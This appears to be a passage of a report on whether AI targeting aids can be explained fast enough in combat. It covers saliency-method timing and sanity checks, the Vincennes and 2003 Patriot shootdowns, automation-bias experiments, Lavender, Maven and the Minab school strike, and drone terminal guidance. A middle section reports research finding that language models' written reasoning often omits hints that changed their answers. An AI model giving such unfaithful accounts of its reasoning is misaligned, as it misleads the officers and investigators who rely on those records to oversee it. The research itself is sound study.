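Measured times fit this. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (2020) reports 0.006 to 0.019 seconds per image for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map, and 26 to 64 seconds for RISE on the same processor. In *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), Grad-CAM explained 210 images in 11 seconds, while RISE took over 75 minutes, or about 22 seconds per image. Newer processors would shorten both times, but RISE would still need thousands of passes.

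LIME, another method that alters the image repeatedly, took about 29 seconds per explanation in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) and about 50 seconds per image in *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024). Because the alterations are random, chance also affects the explanation. In the 2024 paper, five runs on the same image gave substantially different explanations.

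Engineers can also do most of the computing in advance. *FastSHAP* (2021) describes a second network that learns to produce explanations in one pass. On one set of small images, it took over eleven hours to train but could then explain 1,000 images in about two and a half seconds, compared with seven and a half hours for a slower method that estimates the same quantities. This approach suits a force that knows which kinds of target it will face. Against a new kind, the explaining network could fail along with the classifier, and the operator might have no warning of either failure.

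People also need time to read an explanation. The five seconds in the table is a guess at how long it takes to read a simple heat map or a few named concepts.

| Explanation | Extra computing before the decision | Total delay with reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | None | 5 seconds |
| Gradient heat map | 0.01 to 0.02 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 4,000 altered images on 20 processors | 2 seconds | 7 seconds |
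| 4,000 altered images in sequence | 40 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Log now, explain later | A few milliseconds at most | Almost none |

With the quicker methods, almost all the delay comes from the person, so a faster algorithm wouldn't help much. Five seconds is a third of the time the checkpoint operator has, and most of the eight seconds left to an officer who wants time for a second shot at a supersonic missile.

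Logging data for a later explanation avoids almost all of this delay. At 500 megabytes per second, a two-megabyte image takes four milliseconds to save, and the system can save it while it keeps working. An investigator can then repeat even the slowest explanation method until the result stops changing. This cannot help whoever was in the truck, but it may stop the software from repeating the mistake.

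### Is the explanation true?

A quick explanation is little use unless it describes what the model did. Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" at least some of the time, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original model unnecessary. This overstates the problem, since an explanation can leave out detail without being false. For example, "The score falls by half if you hide the tube" is a true statement about the network that anyone can check. But she is right that if a simplified copy agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, users won't be sure which cases fall in the other 10 percent.

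Even a copy that accurately predicts a model's answers can use quite different information. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a copy that used race could predict many of the same answers and give the false impression that the original relied on race.

Heat maps can mislead in another way. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for the same photo of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Such maps tend to highlight edges, so an operator who sees the outline of a truck light up may think the software has good reasons for its label, even though the map would look much the same for any other label.

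Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), proposed a test of whether a heat map reflects what a network has learned. An engineer makes a heat map with the trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and makes another. The second network has learned nothing, so its map should look different. If the two maps look alike, the method is mostly showing the picture rather than what the network learned. In a related test, the engineer trains a network on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, such as "truck" and "tree", and checks whether the map changes.

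According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed a sanity check because their maps did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the result depends on the pictures and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures were specially designed to contain several objects. The paper agrees, however, that nobody should use a method whose maps are independent of the model.

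A force can't rely on an explanation method's general reputation and should repeat the tests on its own software and images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts such tests to software that finds and labels objects within a larger scene, which is closer to what a target-recognition system does.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

Armed forces are also adopting language models as decision aids, for instance to summarize reports or compare courses of action. Many of these models write out steps before they answer. This often improves the answer and gives staff something to read, but it takes time. At 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, a model takes 20 seconds to write 2,000 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 1,500 words. An officer reading 250 words a minute would need six minutes to read them, so she would probably read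 only a summary, which may leave out the step that mattered.

The reasoning can also omit what caused the answer. Suppose an officer asks a model whether a building is a command post and mentions that her colonel thinks it is. The model answers yes and cites the antennas and parked vehicles. If it would have answered no without the colonel's opinion, the written reasons are misleading, and a lawyer who reads them may think the model independently confirmed the colonel's view.

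Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

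Young ran a larger test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. For hints about what the user or an expert believed, which resemble the colonel's opinion, the average was 53.9 percent. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did, which suggests that developers can raise the rate.

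The exact figures are uncertain, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young scored the same cases by three different methods. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of cases in the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent in their final answers. An officer who receives only the answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgments that an investigator could find in the full notes, which is a good reason to log the notes.

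*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what the test measures. It argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect on its reasoning, so searching only for a mention can mislead in both directions. These are fair criticisms, although the study used small models and fairly simple questions. For a commander, an unmentioned hint that changed the answer is still a serious omission, even if every written step contributed to the answer.

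Written reasoning may also become a less useful record. In 2026, some AI developers said their newer models' reasoning was getting harder to read. A model could also do more of its reasoning in its internal numbers, without putting each step into words. That could be faster because the model wouldn't have to generate thousands of tokens, but it would leave no text for an officer to read or an investigator to recover from the log. An armed force that chose such a model for its speed would have to explain the model's decisions from the outside, as with an image classifier.

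## Do explanations help people who must decide quickly?

Explanations can help people who must decide quickly, mainly when they are short and point to something the person can check at a glance. In one experiment, students who could see how a machine had reached its advice decided faster and more accurately. In others, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. Inquiries into two sets of shootdowns suggest that a crew under pressure may need basic facts, such as whether an aircraft is climbing, more than an explanation of how the software works.

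### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain decided to fire about seven minutes after his crew first detected the aircraft. He had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

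The ship's Aegis combat system displayed the battle on four large screens. These could show an aircraft's label, course, speed and distance, but not its altitude in real time. An officer had to look at a smaller readout on a console to see the current altitude.

The crew mislabeled the airliner as an F-14 early on. An operator queried its transponder, a radio that identifies an aircraft, and received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The equipment picked up replies from a chosen distance. The operator had set it to the distance of the airport, and it didn't automatically follow the airliner, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

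In the last half minute before the decision, a crew member began to report that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although it was climbing and his own readout would have shown this. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same information on his console but passed on the report without looking. He later testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack rejects information that doesn't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a simpler error. The captain asked about the contact using its old track number, 4474, which the computer had reassigned to a US Navy jet. The reply that 4474 was descending correctly described the jet, not the contact he was asking about. Both accounts could be partly right.

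People, not Aegis, had identified the aircraft as an F-14, so there was little software reasoning to explain. Showing the evidence for that label might have helped, for example "one military reply near the airport, none since". An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would have directly contradicted the most alarming report. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defense secretary announced psychological testing for the operators and changes to their displays.

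Better displays might not have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the altitude report alone determined the outcome, since the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered repeated warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report might have been pivotal.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one.

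The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but the crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each of roughly 60 batteries had observed every flight, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. At an error rate of one in a million, they would have made two or three such mistakes.

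The Board's public summary doesn't give the amount of time the crews had, and its full report is classified. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe cluttered displays and false targets that simulators had not prepared the crews for. Slides are weak evidence, but the Board also criticized the displays. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

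If the screen had shown that the system classified an object as a missile because of its speed and its path toward the radar, an officer might have asked whether a friendly jet could fly the same way. But her training discouraged that question, and she would have needed other evidence to answer it. The electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and a battery often had weak links to other units. The crew would also have needed the authority to hold fire. The Board recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it.

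### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

The most relevant recent experiment with a military sample, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

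On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This is hard to accept, because only about half of the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it.

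The gap between cadets and civilians seems real, but it may not come from military training. The cadets volunteered in 2025, whereas the civilians took part in 2022, when AI was less familiar. Nor did the experiment test explanations. It did find that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they learned that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, while this made almost no difference to the civilians. This suggests that a test record, which takes no time during an engagement, can affect how officers use a system. (The paper's claim that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner conflicts with the 1988 inquiry, in which Crowe wrote that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft.)

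The civilians came from a larger study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People who knew least about AI switched answers on an AI's advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with moderate knowledge of AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in AI, but switching wasn't always a mistake because the advice was sometimes right.

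People who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Participants also switched more often on the harder rounds. But those rounds combined a shorter time limit with hidden parts of the aircraft, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

### Experiments with explanations

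The most encouraging result comes from a simulation of uncrewed vehicles. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students chose between two vehicles on each of 200 missions, with a time limit. Software recommended a vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and it was right 75 percent of the time. For half of the missions, students saw only how much weight the software gave each factor. For the other half, they also saw how it made its calculations and how conditions such as the weather would affect each plan.

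The fuller display led to faster, more accurate decisions, and the students found the work less demanding. It probably saved time because they no longer had to estimate for themselves how the conditions would affect each vehicle. A heat map over a truck, by contrast, gives the checkpoint operator something extra to interpret.

Earlier experiments of this kind had more mixed results. In two, people used the advice more accurately overall but also became more inclined to agree with it, and most of the improvement came from accepting correct advice more often. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues, fuller information made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. These differences matter for software that marks targets, because an operator who accepts more correct marks may raise her overall accuracy while still approving the same mistaken attacks on farm trucks.

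Written explanations can slow people down without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy didn't improve, and the most persuasive explanations made them much slower.

*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments, which found that making automated systems more transparent generally improved speed and accuracy but could lead people to rely too much on a system when it was wrong. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, showing people more of the system's reasoning had no significant effect on how long they took to reach correct decisions.

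In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people who controlled simulated vehicles decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation. Extra information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though people without one seemed to study the information more closely. Some designers, however, would leave out the recommendation and show people only the evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, describes a move in this direction and suggests that it gives users more control, which may suit a doctor with some time to think.

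### Why an explanation can make things worse

Reading an explanation takes attention as well as time, and a crew already following several events has little attention to spare. DARPA's Explainable AI program found that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse. The adviser on the Vincennes didn't even glance at a number in front of him, so a written explanation on his console would probably not have helped.

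People may also take an explanation as a sign that the software is competent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people who read long explanations tended to believe plausible ones without closely checking their facts or logic. Time pressure leaves even less opportunity to check. The paper proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user trusts the system too little, to avoid adding to excessive trust. This depends on the software estimating the user's trust correctly, which would be difficult in a command post during an attack.

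How much an explanation helps depends partly on the user's expertise. An experienced analyst may see at once that an object the software labels a "gun mount" is an irrigation pipe, while a recruit has to rely on the label. But the recruit also has more to learn. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, explanations could improve performance, particularly for novices, although overreliance on the AI remained a problem. A sensible compromise is to use full explanations in training, where a mistake harms nobody, and to teach operators the software's typical errors there.

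Highly accurate software can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of experiments, which consistently found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If a classifier is right 199 times in 200, an operator who reads every explanation will almost always find that she didn't need to. She will probably stop reading them carefully well before the classifier makes a mistake.

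### Cheaper aids

A confidence rating takes less time to read than an explanation. It is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 90 percent of recommendations rated at 90 percent are correct. Tatasciore and colleagues told half of their students whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When the rating was lower, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Overall, the ratings made no difference to the students' accuracy.

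For example, suppose software gives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. It rates 60 as high confidence, of which 55 are right, and the other 40 as low confidence, of which 20 are right. Rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision.

| What the user does | Correct at high confidence | Correct at low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 55 | 20 | 75 |
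| Rejects everything rated low | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| Checks the low-rated ones and judges 80 percent correctly | 55 | 32 | 87 |

A confidence rating can save a good deal of time when it directs people to an explanation or another source, even if it achieves little by itself. In this example, it cuts the number of checks from 100 to 40. The rating helps only if the user has the time and means to check. Pilots in an earlier study often rejected all low-confidence advice about ice on their aircraft, including the advice that was right.

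A warning about unfamiliar input would tell the operator that an image is unlike those the software was trained on. When a loaded farm truck arrives at the checkpoint on a February evening, it could read "few training images at dusk". This may be more useful than the software's confidence, since a classifier can be highly confident about an image unlike any it has seen. Tatasciore and colleagues didn't test such warnings, but they cite experiments in which similar notices, such as one that fog might affect a vehicle's speed unpredictably, helped people use advice. If half the vehicles arrive after dark, though, a warning on every one of them will soon stop being useful to the operator.

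Designers can also force a pause before the operator accepts a recommendation. *AI Knows Best?* cites a study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that making people think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. But in the earlier example of a base facing 40 drones, a three-second pause for each drone would cut the number its four operators can review from 24 to 20. Using those three seconds for a specific check would be better than simply waiting. After the Vincennes case, Crowe wanted senior officers to confirm any important report, such as a change in altitude, that arrived as the captain was about to fire.

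The best evidence for a simpler aid comes from a task much like the one at the checkpoint. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a short decision tree for approaching vehicles. If a vehicle carries more than one person, the soldier treats it as harmless. If the driver is alone and doesn't slow down or stop, she treats it as hostile. If he slows down or stops, she treats it as hostile only if there is another sign of a threat, such as an intelligence report.

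In a laboratory experiment, people learned this tree faster than a fuller tree or a table of risks, applied it more accurately under time pressure and remembered it better. All three aids gave the same answers, so the advantage came from how the tree presented the rule. Keller and colleagues also report that an earlier version of the tree cut false alarms by 60 percent compared with unaided soldiers.

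Such a rule could also help a soldier check an opaque classifier. If the software marks a truck as hostile and she can see a family inside, the disagreement gives her a reason to look again. But an enemy who learns the rule can exploit it by putting a passenger in the vehicle.

### The case for human judgment

Some soldiers argue from experience that a person should make the final decision to kill. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorized his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

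Ramos still thinks letting a machine make that decision would be a mistake. He argues that a classifier compares patterns, while a soldier in a city street has to judge people's intentions. A child crouching by the road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing. He also thinks an AI that pointed out contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome that day.

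One could reply that his own story is about human error, as are many others. Keller and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 reports from checkpoints in Afghanistan. Soldiers' false alarms injured or killed 204 civilians, and the reports recorded no successful defense against a suicide car bomber. If software made fewer such mistakes in the same conditions, a general preference for human judgment would lead to more deaths.

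But in the Vincennes case, the captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, judged the contact correctly. He saw on his own radar that it was climbing steadily, noticed that it gave off none of an F-14's electronic signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its crew, with their more advanced radar, had reached the same conclusion.

Ramos makes a good case for AI that warns a commander when the evidence conflicts. But his one incident can't show that a person will make fewer errors than a machine in every kind of ground combat. His argument is also moral. He told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his, and better accuracy alone wouldn't give a machine that kind of accountability.

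### From the laboratory to combat

Laboratory findings about basic limits of attention probably carry over best to a real attack, because people there also have to divide their attention and are unlikely to read long explanations more carefully than students do. The exact error rates are much less likely to carry over, because the participants were not afraid or exhausted and had little at stake. West Point offered its cadets a tiny amount of course credit, and Tatasciore's students could earn up to 30 Australian dollars.

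Results could be worse in combat than in the laboratory. The advice in the cadet experiment was wrong about half the time, and the students' software was wrong a quarter of the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas operators of a reliable weapon may not see an error for months. Results could also be better in combat, since a trained crew knows its equipment and may have practiced what to do when that equipment fails.

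Most of these experiments also tested one person at one screen. On the Vincennes, a crew member's false report of a descent passed to a trusted adviser and then to the captain, and each listener had reason to believe the man who told him. An explanation on the crew member's screen would have reached the captain only if someone had repeated it.

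## What happened when AI-assisted targeting was used at high tempo?

In Gaza and Iran, people reportedly checked targets less thoroughly when software could propose them faster. Israeli intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender and did not have to find out why it had marked him. Before a US strike destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, planners relied on old data, and officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say some staff also trusted their software too much. In Ukraine, some drones complete attacks by themselves, mainly because jamming cuts their radio link. None of these cases clearly shows an armed force replacing an explainable system with a faster, opaque one.

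Most of the detail about Gaza and Minab comes from people who spoke anonymously, and neither military has published the records that would confirm or refute their accounts.

### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that estimated how likely a person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members, searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for similar people, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

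A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of features that a targeting machine could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. In a war that drives most people from their homes, changing address is weak evidence that someone is a fighter.

According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army approved its general use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred and judged about 90 percent of the marks correct. If the same rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the number could be between about 2,400 and 5,000.

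Even that range holds only if the score needed for a mark stayed the same, and the officers said it changed. Suppose 1,000 people score above 80 and 900 of them are militants. If the army lowers the threshold to 60, and this adds another 1,000 people of whom only 500 are militants, the share of wrong marks rises from 10 to 30 percent. That share also depends on how "militant" is defined. One source said that the training data included civil defense workers, so the software could have learned to mark people like them.

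The officers said they used their 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss a man marked by mistake. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp". The army also reportedly didn't require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a mark, even though doing so might have helped them learn something about why the machine had marked someone.

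These targets did not require reviews as short as 20 seconds. At ten minutes each, 37,000 reviews would take about 6,200 person-hours, which fifty officers working ten hours a day could finish in just over twelve days. According to The Conversation, +972 also reported on a system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the military when marked men returned home, often to their families. A man who has come home for the night usually stays there for hours, which would usually leave time for a longer review.

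Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and facilities instead of people. +972 had earlier reported that it generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer compared the result to a "mass assassination factory". In November 2023 the Israeli military described the Gospel as a tool that produced targets quickly and gave recommendations to a human analyst. Since the military has acknowledged using software to find targets faster, the dispute is mainly about Lavender and how carefully people checked the results.

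### The Israeli military's account

The military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one, The Washington Times (2024) reported. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack.

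The full statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), also described a procedure in which analysts must independently examine each proposed target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. Under that procedure, officers must weigh each strike's expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians.

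The two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender does. Their claims about review could both be true, because a directive may require an independent examination and an officer may still spend only 20 seconds on it. A log of when each target appeared on screen and when somebody approved it would largely settle the question about review, although it couldn't show how carefully the officer had thought.

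*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but warns that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools, including these, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The officers' testimony is more credible because it is detailed and damaging to their own side, but it is still six people's account of a large organization.

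### How Maven turns data into a proposed target

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system made by the US company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture for commanders, according to Bloomberg's investigation of the Minab strike, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

A target can enter the system in two ways. Image classifiers may find an object, such as a missile launcher, in drone video, and the software then places it on a shared map with its position and the time. Or staff may load a site that an intelligence database already lists as military. In both cases, the software gathers the military's information on the object, and staff can propose it as a target and match it with a weapon. Analysts, lawyers and commanders are then supposed to review the target before a crew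 fires.

In the best-known claim about staff savings, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven in exercises could match the work of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it covers output but not how many targets each group got wrong.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists for the war with Iran from hours to several minutes, including assessing how each target fitted the aims of the operation. Staff could use the time saved to check the listed sites. But US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and the officials said that the order for such a large assault left less time to finalize targets.

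### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. By Bloomberg's count, they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes a provincial governor as saying that the strike came at 10:45 a.m., an hour after the first attacks on Iran. The planners wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a serious military reason for haste. But this target was a building that could not move and had been a school for years.

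The school's land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility when staff loaded it into Maven, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

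The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that, according to the New York Times, targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures from 2017 and 2018. Their images may have been older than reported, or may have shown the changes without anyone recognizing a school.

The evidence for each suspected cause differs a great deal in strength.

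| Suspected cause | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Satellite images that outsiders can check, and officials' accounts of the database and the 2019 note | Strong |
| Too little human review | Officials say that planners had less time and that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Fairly strong, but a fuller review might also have missed the school |
| Too much trust in AI | Officials say that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information | Anonymous testimony, which Palantir partly disputes |
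| AI mistaking the school for a military building | None made public | None |

Old data is therefore the best-supported cause. The military's label was wrong before the site entered Maven, so the error could have happened without the software misreading an image. Bloomberg's account doesn't make clear whether an algorithm or staff raised the site's priority. Old data had caused such errors before AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because American databases gave the wrong location for it.

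On human review, the officials pointed to Pete Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. Central Command, which carried out the strike, had its team cut from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. They include mapping the civilians around a target, and a specialist looking for schools would have had a reasonable chance of finding this one.

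The link to AI is that some staff expected Maven to catch old information. The officials couldn't say why, although the expectation resembles the automation bias found in experiments. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The officials and the company could both be right, since the software may have worked as its contract required while staff relied on it for a check it was never required to perform.

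Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, who said it had already caught some. If it works as described, it adds almost no human time unless it finds a problem.

An explanation of Maven's output might not have saved the school. "Listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility" would have accurately explained why the site was on the list, and it would have made the strike look justified. A date beside it, such as "last confirmed 2016", would have given an officer a reason to check again. She could read the date in two seconds, but if hundreds of entries were equally old, she would also need time and permission to remove some of them.

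### An investigation that remains unpublished

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, the officials told Bloomberg. By early March, a preliminary review had found a US "targeting error", Turse reported. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised, "we'll share it when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In mid-July, lawmakers demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The next day, President Trump said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

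In September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to release the report after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The findings were still unpublished in late November, according to an Atlantic article relayed in Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*. Draft defense bills in both houses of Congress would require their release, but the House version's 30-day deadline would start only when the investigation was complete.

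A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target. The State Department rejected the report and said it gave the findings no credibility. The lawyer Gabor Rona, who does not defend the strike, argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

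The UN mission could study the damage and satellite images, but only the Pentagon can show what Maven displayed on the screen, who accepted the site and how long they looked at it. The Pentagon appears to have reconstructed much of this internally. The targeting process may therefore have been traceable even though the public hasn't seen the evidence. But good logs don't guarantee accountability when the force that keeps them also decides who sees them.

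### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, the main problem is keeping the pilot connected to the drone. A pilot steers a small attack drone by the video it sends back, and a jammer drowns out the signals by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The noise gets stronger as the drone approaches the jammer. Hills and buildings also block the signal when the drone descends, so the connection often fails in the last few hundred meters.

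Terminal guidance lets a drone complete its attack after losing the link to its pilot. While the link still works, the pilot selects a target on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores the pattern of pixels around the target, searches each new frame for the closest match, and steers to keep that match in the center. A drone that simply flew to the target's last known position could miss a moving target. At 25 meters per second, it would take 20 seconds to cover the last 500 meters, while a truck moving at 10 meters per second would travel 200 meters.

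Speed is part of the appeal of onboard computers, which avoid most of the delay in sending video to a pilot. If the video arrives a fifth of a second late, the drone is already five meters beyond where the pilot sees it. But the larger gain is that more drones hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and manufacturers have an interest in high figures. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit that needed 100 drones for 15 hits would now need 20.

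Both sides also fly drones that unroll a thin fiber-optic cable and send video through it, so jammers can't block the signal. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. If speed were the main reason for autonomy, a cable would do little to reduce demand for autonomy.

Such a drone is only semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but the pilot loses the ability to call off the attack. If smoke hides the truck for a second, the tracker may lock onto an ambulance behind it. An explanation would be useless at that point because nobody could use it to stop the attack.

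Jamming earlier in the flight creates pressure for more autonomy. If the link fails five kilometers from the front, the pilot never sees a target to select. The drone then has to turn back, hit a location chosen in advance, or search for a target by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon.

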